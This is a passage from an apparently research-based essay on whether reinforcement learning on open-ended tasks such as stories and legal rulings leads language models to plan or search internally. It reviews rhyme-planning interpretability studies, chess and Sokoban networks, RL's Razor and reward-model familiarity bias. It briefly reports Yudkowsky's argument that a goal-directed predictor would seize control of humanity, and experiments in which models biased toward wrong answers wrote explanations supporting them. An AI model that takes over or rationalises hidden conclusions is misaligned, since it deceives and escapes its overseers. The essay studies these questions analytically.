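Compared with guessing at random, picking the correct answer takes two bits of selection with 4 choices and five bits with 32. The reasoning model outperformed the other model only when the correct answer was a smaller share of the choices, as the argument would predict. But its lead barely grew beyond eight choices, and each score has a standard error of about two points. The two models also differ in ways other than their use of reasoning.

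On LEXam's essay questions, R1 led V3 by 3.4 points, 55.9 to 52.5. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.5 with reasoning and 56.0 without. Fan and colleagues compared their AI graders with three legal experts on 50 answers. The graders' scores were usually closer to the average of two experts' scores than the third expert's were. Poor grading is therefore a less likely explanation for the small gains on these essays than for the small gains on stories.

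Even when questions have exact answers, reasoning can add only a few points if a model already does well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school admission test, where each question has one correct answer. On 1,037 practice questions, reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. On a separate test of 77 questions, it raised GPT-5's score from 93.5% to 98.7%, reducing its errors from five to one.

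Other legal tests suggest that the kind of work matters too. In *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test of environmental law enforcement, reasoning improved DeepSeek V4-Pro's checking of complaints by 31.7 points but its analysis of full inquiries by only 8.1. Reasoning made models worse at some tasks with varied or poorly organised inputs. *AR-BENCH* (2026) found that reasoning models were better at correcting faulty judgments, while general models were better at detecting and classifying the errors. Correcting a judgment seems more open-ended than detecting an error, so this result doesn't fit a simple rule that reasoning helps less on more open-ended tasks.

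### When a ruling has to match the court's

Tests of complete rulings, like many rewards for legal tasks, often measure agreement with one recorded outcome. For *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 3,462 Chinese judgments and scored AI-written versions by how well they matched the originals. To score a prison term, they divided the difference between the model's sentence and the court's by the longer of the two, then subtracted the result from 1.

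Suppose we used this formula to score predictions for the extortion case in the 1974 sentencing study, and the recorded sentence was the median, 10 years. A prediction of 3 years would score 0.3 and one of 20 years would score 0.5, although real judges chose both sentences. A reasoning model could do well on such a test by predicting the recorded sentence more accurately, without writing a better-justified ruling. *GLARE* (2025) found that reasoning models predicted outcomes in Chinese cases better than ordinary models did, but those predictions were also scored against recorded outcomes.

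*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), by contrast, treated sound legal reasoning as more important than agreement with the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, because a model may disagree when a case is ambiguous. A test of written reasoning on rulings would likewise need graders who accept either verdict in a case like Tom's if the draft justifies it well.

### What a fair comparison would equalise

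For a fair comparison, researchers could choose story prompts and mathematics problems that leave a model the same room for improvement, because it passes both equally often without written reasoning, perhaps 40% of the time. They could then compare the share of failures that reasoning removes in each, instead of comparing points on different scales.

The graders would also have to be as good at noticing improvements in stories as in calculations. To test this, researchers could plant a wrong sign in some calculations and a contradiction in some stories, such as a lighthouse keeper who is alone on his rock in one paragraph and dining with his wife in the next. If the graders caught far more of the wrong signs, the comparison would be biased. Researchers could also let human readers answer "equally good", so that readers with no preference would not appear to disagree.

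Giving AI graders time to reason might help. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually made them more accurate on legal answers. Reasoning may not help in fiction, since Raychev and colleagues found that stories declined more when models were trained with graders that reasoned before choosing.

Training effort is the hardest condition to equalise. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics and logic. A fair experiment would start with a model that had no such training, then give one copy reinforcement learning on stories and another the same amount on mathematics. It would reward only the final answers, because rewarding a model for usefully reconsidering its work would directly teach the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure.

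Researchers could also use the story prompts to test the argument more directly by training two copies of the model with different graders. One grader would accept any competent story, and the other would accept only stories better than 90% of the starting model's stories. If the argument is right, the copy with the stricter grader should learn to try out and reject more plots in its written reasoning, provided that enough of its early stories passed for it to learn at all.

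## Do language models plan internally when they write?

A model can plan without writing out its reasoning, so the small gains that stories get from written reasoning don't show how much it plans internally. Researchers look for this planning in a model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute for each token as it reads and writes. Unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every text.

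### How to test for a hidden plan

Suppose a model has just written the first line of a couplet, ending in "light". If a probe can predict from the model's activations at the line break that the second line will end in "night", the model may have chosen that rhyme before starting the line.

A probe's correct prediction isn't enough to show planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, even though counting in twos takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses. The activations just after "light" will probably carry traces of its sound whether or not those traces affect the next line.

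Researchers therefore change the activations and check whether the text changes too. They can erase a pattern, add one (*steering*) or copy in activations from a different text (*patching*). If a model would have written "night" but writes "free" after researchers copy in activations from a poem whose first line ends in "sea", those activations help determine the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word or idea has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word or idea (*forward planning*), and it must also shape the words that come before so that the later one fits (*backward planning*). A model continuing the sentence "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning,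 because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

### A carrot and a rabbit

The best-known evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet by writing that the man's hunger was "like a starving rabbit". They used an auxiliary network to break the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that each respond to roughly one concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

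They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model instead described the hunger as "a powerful habit" (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the Plan?*, 2026). The word "like", which sets up the comparison with an animal, also disappeared. This is evidence of backward planning because the change affected more than the last word.

According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), the intervention had an effect at only one position in the prompt, the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting the feature for a different word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tool may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

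The 70% figure shows that a target word can control a whole line once researchers have inserted it into the model. It is weaker evidence of how often a target word arises without intervention. The study covered few poems and only one proprietary model, which outside researchers couldn't examine in the same way.

### Planning in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that needed fewer resources, so that they could run it on many models. They collected first lines ending in words from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "sick" and those that rhyme with "pain". For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of 85 lines from each of two families and subtracted one average from the other. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line and had the model write the second line.

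Steering worked on all 23 models in the study, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering. In one example, a first line ended in "wing" and Gemma2 9B completed the couplet with a line about joy that "will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it instead wrote about something "bathed in a golden light".

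To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. For example, they gave it only "And stood for years, enduring every", from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". If the model had written this line to lead up to a rhyme with "brick", it should supply "trick" more often than chance. Every model supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

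Some of this effect may not require planning. A first line that ends in "night" may be about darkness, and a second line about darkness may naturally end in "light". Steering may carry over some of these associations along with the sound.

### Looking back instead of planning ahead

Hanna and Ameisen got less encouraging results from five models in the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

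When they traced how the larger models did this, they found little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Features that track the approaching end of a line became active when the second line was nearly complete. The model used these features to retrieve the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme, and the larger models produced the new one about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't seem to make it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the steered second line and the original one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. It produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so they concluded that the models planned forward but did little backward planning.

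Researchers found features for a specific upcoming word in a minority of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets. Often the word needed a few others to lead up to it, such as "night" in the phrase "in the night". The researchers then activated features like these while models continued 100 passages from simple prose stories. The larger models more often wrote a suitable phrase that included the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Models can therefore plan a few words ahead in prose when researchers supply the target word. The experiment did not test how often models do this when no target is supplied.

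### What happens at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model stores information about its rhyme. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes a word or more into the second line.

They then patched activations. For example, they took a first line ending in "fright" and copied in activations from the same line ending in "fear". They did this at either the last word or the line break, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the substituted word. The table shows some results from patching every layer, with 100 completions per figure.

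| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In its early layers, the last word of the first line determined the rhyme, but around layer 30 the line break took over. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, components that move information between tokens. The other models kept using the last word while they wrote, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. So a model doesn't always use information that a probe can read. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B.

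Jacopin looked for the same effect in four smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In one set of 720 lines by Gemma 2 2B, 703 began with the injected word, "around". A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymed with the original poem.

When Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the final word, the number of lines ending in that word's rhyme family fell from 20 without the injection to 4 with it. Without this exclusion, the count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but it included lines that started with the injected word, such as "around", and repeated it at the end.

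Jacopin also ran a test that didn't depend on finding the right features. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Copying all the activations at the line break from one poem to the other changed the rhyme of the next line in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected an effect of about 1.4%, but it covered only Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" in these models and avoids saying that the results refute the earlier study, which used a far larger model.

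### Why the rhyme studies disagree

The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui found the same split between Gemma3 27B and the other models they tested. Jacopin looked at the line break in small models and found almost nothing there, as did Ma and Rui.

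The studies differ mainly in what they count as a plan. Suppose a model writes most of its second line without regard to rhyme, then attends to "pain" at the end of the first line and picks "rain". Changing the activations at "pain" will change the rhyme, just as rewriting the first line would. Maar and colleagues treat a representation of the rhyme sound at "pain" as forward planning. Ma and Rui describe most of the same models as relying on the first line's last word throughout, and look for a separate place where the model stores its rhyme before it starts writing the second line.

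The tests of backward planning also differ. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for the missing word, so the only clues were in the second line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and steered strongly towards the new rhyme. That may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between, because the steering already had a stronger effect. The first test could therefore detect a weak tendency to write towards a rhyme that the second might miss.

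The choice of tool also affects the results. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished couplet and traced which features had contributed to its last word. Jacopin searched for features that push the model to output a given word, and such features tend to act on the next word. The patching test removes this bias toward the next word. Hanna and Ameisen, like Lindsey and colleagues, worked back from the rhyming words of finished couplets but still found little backward planning in the Qwen3 models, so the choice of tool can't explain all of the disagreement.

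The studies give good evidence that some models prepare a rhyme before they write the line, and that many others mostly find one only when they need it. Larger models tend to be better at preparing rhymes, and Maar and colleagues found that this ability was stronger after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest experiment helps explain why a model would learn to plan. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural completion is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article first. To choose "an", it has to anticipate a word that starts with a vowel sound.

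The test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The two smallest models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, did that. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters sometimes got "an" right, and the model with 14 billion did so more than 80% of the time. All the models did well on "a".

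Inside the larger models, features for "accountant" became active at the word "is", before the article. These features activated others that promote "an". To test how important the planning features were, the researchers switched them off when a model had answered correctly and raised them to five times their usual strength when it had answered wrongly.

Switching the features off made models worse at "an" but had almost no effect on "a". Strengthening them greatly improved performance on "an", even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, and again had almost no effect on "a". Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help.

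Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features promote "an" directly, simply because "an" and "accountant" often occur together. When they strengthened these features while holding all the others fixed, most of the effect disappeared, so the planning features work largely through intermediate ones. Models could also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is less plausible for a related task. Told that four of five dogs have left, a model has to write "there is" before the number 1. Some smaller models worked out the number correctly but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

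These results fit the idea that models learn to plan ahead where the easy answer fails. Writing "a" by habit works for most nouns, so planning adds almost nothing except for the minority where the habit gives the wrong answer. The fourth premise of the argument about judgement tasks predicts this pattern, since heuristics should be enough wherever they usually produce acceptable answers.

But the models had about as many planning features for "a" nouns as for "an" nouns. They apparently represented the coming noun in both cases, even though the noun changed the article only in the harder ones. An ability that a model learns for a minority of prompts can therefore be active on all of them. If prompts like the diary that reads both ways teach a model to plan, it may also plan when it writes an ordinary lighthouse story that would have passed without planning.

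Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning develops late because it is hard to learn. A model has to learn both to represent a future word and to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. In the models they studied, choosing an article and completing a couplet used distinct mechanisms. They suggest that a model learns to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve its predictions, and that a small model may have the capacity for one kind of planning but not another.

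Hanna and Ameisen also point out that during pretraining, the model receives the real next word whatever it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction still follows "an". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so once it has written "a", it must find a noun that fits or make a grammatical mistake. They suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan. If so, reinforcement learning on stories could encourage planning even when the grader accepts many endings, because a careless early sentence can leave the model with no good way to finish.

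### Look-ahead in chess

The evidence for look-ahead is stronger in chess puzzles than in couplets, and the best answer to a chess puzzle is more clearly defined. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning move, that the Leela network solved and a weaker version did not. They altered the network's activations on one square at a time and found that the destination square of the player's second move mattered far more than most others. Altering the activations on that square in one layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%.

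They also found an attention head that carries information back from that later move to the immediate one. In over a tenth of the puzzles, removing a single connection in this head, one number out of about 1.5 million, could lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. This closely resembles backward planning in a couplet, where a later step also affects the choice of an earlier one.

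The look-ahead can extend further than those first experiments showed. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the seventh move in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though probes predicted that move much less accurately than nearer ones. The strength of the look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the activations on squares relevant to one line often led the network to choose the other. The network therefore seems to keep more than one continuation available, which is closer to search than looking ahead along a single line.

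*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives a reason to doubt that the network reliably compares these continuations. It describes 8,648 puzzles in which the network preferred the correct move at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The usual signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles. In many cases, the correct move was a sacrifice and the network switched to a quieter move. When the researchers steered the network away from its learned preference for safe play, it recovered the right answer in 71.7% of these puzzles.

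The Leela network has a second output that estimates each player's chance of winning. The researchers applied it to the positions after the correct move and after the move the network chose. The estimate was higher for the correct move in 97% of these puzzles, so a search that ranked the two moves by this estimate would nearly always have picked the right one. The network can therefore look ahead and evaluate positions, but it doesn't consistently combine the two to choose its move.

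These experiments can't show that having only one winning move causes a network to learn look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with a single winning move because they expected look-ahead to be easiest to find there. To test whether the number of acceptable moves matters, researchers would need to compare these puzzles with equally difficult positions in which many moves win.

### A network that builds and prunes paths

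The closest known case to internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game through reinforcement learning, with no hand-written search.

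The network stores its plan in activations that indicate, for each square, which direction it will push a box that reaches that square. It builds paths from both the boxes and the targets, one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can develop. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

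Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this map. Erasing the contents of the 59 groups of activations that held paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 groups reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers could also make the agent take a different action of their choice about 88% of the time by altering the stored paths. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it could solve a 40-by-40 level once the researchers made the mechanism that extends paths 1.4 times as strong.

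*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar signs of planning in a weaker Sokoban agent with a different arrangement of layers. The agent gradually refined its plan and benefited from extra time to compute before it moved.

A player can often push the boxes in a Sokoban level in a different order, or take a longer route, and still solve it, so the level has no sharp optimum in the strict sense. Search is useful because most sequences of moves fail, some wrong pushes can't be undone, and each level has a new layout. Like the hash game, Sokoban suggests that the pressure to search depends more on how often easy answers pass than on how many acceptable answers exist.

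### Holding a target and comparing candidates

Planning and search are different abilities, and a model can do one without the other. It can choose "night" as the last word of a line because it associates that word with "light", then write a line that leads there, without comparing any alternatives. That is planning without search. A model could also do a small search without planning, by comparing five candidates for the next word without representing any later one.

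A mesa-optimiser has to search among options as well as represent a target. The features for "accountant" show one target and its effect on the choice between "a" and "an". They don't show that the model compared "accountant" with alternatives such as "bookkeeper".

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are slightly better evidence of search, because two candidates were active at once. But a model can activate several associations without evaluating them, and the strongest may determine which word it writes. To find search in a couplet, researchers would have to identify the candidates, find an internal score for how well each would serve the poem, and show that changing the score changes the choice. If lowering the score for "rabbit" made the model write "habit" while its representation of both words stayed the same, that would be good evidence of search.

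The Sokoban network meets more of these conditions. It represents the targets, develops competing paths and drops those that lead nowhere. But the strength of a path may not be a score on an explicit objective, since a path may be strong merely because the network can extend it easily. None of the rhyme studies shows a language model doing anything comparable.

### From rhymes to stories and rulings

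Researchers study rhyme because planning is easy to detect when they know roughly where the planned word will appear and what it must sound like. But the rhyme also makes a couplet a poor substitute for a typical judgement task. It rules out most last words, so a model that ignores it will usually fail.

Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later words in a broad collection of ordinary texts. The predictions got less accurate the further ahead the word was, and at eight tokens they were no better than guesses based on how common each word is. In couplets, the rhyme was also about eight tokens from the line break on average, but the probes predicted it far more accurately.

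Models may still plan when they write prose. A model might represent that the lighthouse keeper will drown without representing the word eight tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen note that other researchers have read attributes of a coming story, or the topic of the next paragraph, from a model's activations. Those studies didn't show that this information caused the model to write what it did. In a stronger test, researchers would change the model's representation of the drowning before the story starts, then check whether it still mentions the storm and the loose railing that would have set up the drowning.

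The rhyme results also reflect how these models were trained. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the exact next word of an existing text, so the model gets no credit for an equally good alternative, even in a story. We therefore can't infer from evidence of planning in a pretrained model what a model would learn from a grader who accepts any competent ending.

For rulings, the relevant plan would usually be a verdict. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote explanations that supported it. They interpret this as both kinds of planning, since the answer seems to exist before the explanation and to shape it. A model could write a ruling in Tom's case the same way, settling on enforcement first and then choosing reasons for it. The ruling might be well organised and even acceptable, although the model never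 considered refusing to enforce the contract.

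## What decides a model's behaviour when selection leaves it open?

Suppose a grader passes every competent ruling in Tom's case. A model that weighs both verdicts before writing then earns the same reward as one that enforces every contract out of habit, so something other than the reward has to determine which of the two training produces. The bias towards simple policies may be one factor. The others are probably the starting model, the human text it learned to imitate, the tastes of its graders and the skills it learned on other tasks.

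### Staying close to the starting model

When many policies solve a new task equally well, reinforcement learning tends to find one whose answers stay close to those of the starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make this claim in *RL's Razor*, a study of why models lose old skills when they learn new ones.

In one study, copies of the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct were trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and copies of a robot-control model were trained to pick up a can. In each case, some copies learned by imitating example answers, and others by reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reinforcement-learning copies improved at the new task and kept their older skills almost intact. The copies that imitated examples lost older skills as they improved, most sharply in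 mathematics.

To study the cause, the researchers built a small network for a task with several acceptable answers. The network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any even digit if the pictured digit is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For an image of an 8, the acceptable answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

Suppose the starting network answers "8" 30% of the time, "4" 20%, "6" 8%, "2" 2% and an odd digit 40%. Removing the odd answers, which fail, and keeping the rest in proportion takes about 0.7 bits of selection. Teaching the network to answer "2" every time takes about 5.6 bits, although both policies always pass. Reinforcement learning tends towards the policy closer to the starting network, while imitation trains the network towards whichever policy the examples show.

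The distance between the starting and trained models' answers on the new task, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose example answers as close as possible to the starting network's own. Reinforcement learning seems to keep the model close to its starting answers because it trains on answers the model already gives. Rejection sampling, which also uses the model's own answers, performed about as well as GRPO, but a method that learned from outside examples of good and bad answers did not.

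Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training with a pass/fail reward converges to the passing policy closest to the starting one. Dymetman calculated this same smallest change. The conditions matter because Dymetman's toy model could not represent the resulting policy exactly, and strong training moved the model much further from its starting policy than the smallest change would have.

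For stories with a lenient grader, the result suggests that a model that starts with stock plots will mostly keep using them. The grader also puts no pressure on a model that already compares plots to stop. However, two models can give similar answers by different methods. In the small network, changes to the answers predicted forgetting much better than changes to the parameters and activations did, and large changes to the parameters sometimes caused no forgetting. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which rulings a model will write than to how it will arrive at them.

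### Does imitating a judge require reasoning like one?

The starting model has already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. In the 2019 exchange, Mikulik suggested that imitating judges or novelists might produce a human-like reasoner with goals. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter set out a related argument, which they trace to Yudkowsky. According to this argument, a model has to predict what people would do in order to imitate them, and very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to and think about. Those decisions need a goal, which is to predict accurately.

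Yudkowsky argues that this goal-directed process would then try to take control of humanity, because more resources would help it predict. Cohen and Hutter reject that step. The process has only ever affected the computation that produces the prediction, so the simplest account it could form of its own effects would include only that computation. They also point out that no person has ever taken control of humanity, so a model that did would be a very poor imitation of one. These replies address the danger of such a process but don't show that imitation is possible without one.

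Even if imitating a judge well requires search, the model's search may differ from the judge's. The model could compare possible next paragraphs by how likely the judge is to write them. Or it could compare possible verdicts by how well they serve the judge's aims, such as fairness to both sides, and only this second kind of search would give it something like a judge's goals.

Imitation may also work without either kind of search. A published novel contains the plot its author chose and usually leaves out the rejected ones. A model can learn which plots novelists tend to choose without learning how they compare the alternatives.

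*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal paper, cites studies in which language models closely reproduced ordinary people's legal judgements and appeared to have learned the patterns of reasoning behind them. This fits the idea that models that imitate people's answers also learn how people reach them. But a model could also reproduce the judgements by learning which answer people usually give to each type of question, so accurate predictions alone don't show that it learned the reasoning.

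A better test would use decisions whose written explanations leave out what influenced them. A model that had learned only the surface patterns of judges' writing would follow the reasons they give, while one that had reconstructed how judges decide should also respond to the influences they don't mention.

### An AI judge and 31 human judges

An experiment on human judges provides such a case. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied how a weak precedent bore on the appeal and whether the defendant had sympathetic but legally irrelevant characteristics.

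The precedent had no detectable effect on how the judges ruled, while the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other considerations of law and policy but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics.

Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with the language model GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. GPT-4o tended to choose whichever ruling the precedent supported, and the defendant's character did not strongly affect its choice. The human judges' choices depended more on who the defendant was. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 judges with 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* and found that the students followed the law, as GPT-4o did, while the judges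 ruled according to their sympathies.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would decide and, in another version, by telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and the two researchers edited.

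GPT-4o thus came closer to what the judges wrote than to what they did. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner thinks this is because AI systems learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind them. This supports the view that imitation can stop at surface patterns.

The evidence is limited, though. GPT-4o's post-training may have taught it to apply rules strictly, so a model trained only to imitate text might have ruled differently. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions of the case. The effect of sympathy also may not extend to other cases. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case, and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions and at best weak evidence that the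 law did.

The result also doesn't show whether GPT-4o searched. It might have compared how well each verdict fitted the precedent, or it might simply have learned to follow precedent. Its consistency is not necessarily a virtue. Posner and Saran argue that human judges can depart from rules when following them would lead to bad results, in a passage from the study quoted by Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor.

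A stronger test of imitation would use a pretrained model with no post-training, and many cases in which researchers know what influenced real judges. Even a model that matched the judges in every case might be using learned associations, such as a link between sympathetic defendants and lighter outcomes. To tell whether it reasoned towards a goal, researchers would need to test how it evaluates the two verdicts internally, as they would for "rabbit" and "habit" in the couplet.

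### Many acceptable answers and one favourite

Language models also return to the same few ideas on tasks that are much more open than an appeal. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers, chose 100 of them, and had each of 25 models answer each request 50 times. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and answers drawn at random from the whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2.

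A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of model-request pairs. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) questioned how much these figures show. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't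 explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected human answers, which would show how much people's responses to the same requests vary.

However, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% included a river. The rest compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver or something rarer. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so this result overstates how repetitive the models are in general.

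### How a small bias breaks ties

If a grader would accept an unusual answer as readily as a familiar one, it isn't obvious why training would favour the familiar one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters give familiar answers slightly higher marks, a preference model trained on those marks will learn to do the same, and training a language model with it will amplify the difference.

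Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, and measured familiarity by how probable a pretrained model found each answer. Raters tended to score the more probable answer as more helpful. The researchers describe the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the starting model)

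plus a term for noise. Here α is the strength of the bias, and α = 0 means no bias. They estimated it at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another.

Equally correct answers can differ in quality, so α may overestimate bias. A familiar phrasing may also be clearer, and raters could reasonably find it more helpful.

The formula shows what even a modest bias can do. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, with a strength β. Among answers of equal true quality, the best policy under this reward makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power

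γ = 1 + α/β

The table applies this to three equally good endings for the lighthouse story. The starting probabilities are invented.

| γ | The keeper drowns | The keeper repairs the lamp | The keeper marries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

Without the bias, the endings keep their original proportions, as they would after the smallest change under a pass/fail reward. With the bias, the most common ending displaces the others, even though the grader judges all three stories equally good. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model (a larger β) reduces the effect.

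AI graders may break ties in other ways too. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Among answers that people rated about equally, scores from reward models and AI judges matched the human averages less well than across all the answers. Some of that drop is expected, because there is less real difference to measure when ratings are close. But any difference in a grader's scores still affects training, even when it doesn't correspond to anything readers care about.

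The rarer answers don't disappear from the model. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers at once, with a probability for each. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when the models were asked for a single answer, and the method recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. The stated probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as asking for many answers without them, and sometimes worse.

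A bias towards familiar text contradicts the premise that training rewards all acceptable answers about equally. Yet it puts little pressure on a model to learn search, because it favours the answer the starting model is already most likely to write. A grader that favoured surprising answers would add more pressure, since the model would have to find an ending that was both unusual and good. Repeated answers don't show whether a model searches, because a model that compared twenty plots and picked the most familiar would keep choosing the same one, as would a model that had memorised it.

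### Skills learned on other tasks

A general-purpose model also learns mathematics and programming, where it often helps to try a method and reject it if it fails. The model might then do the same when it writes an essay, even if essay graders never rewarded this.

There is little direct evidence for this. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their abilities to related tasks better than models trained by imitation. But essays are not closely related to mathematics, and better scores on a new task could come from other skills, such as following instructions carefully.

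Their experiments weakly suggest that transfer is limited. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the small Qwen model's scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and programming barely changed. If the model had started to search usefully on those tests, some of the scores should have risen. But none of the tests involved writing essays or stories, many had short answers, and a larger model might transfer more.

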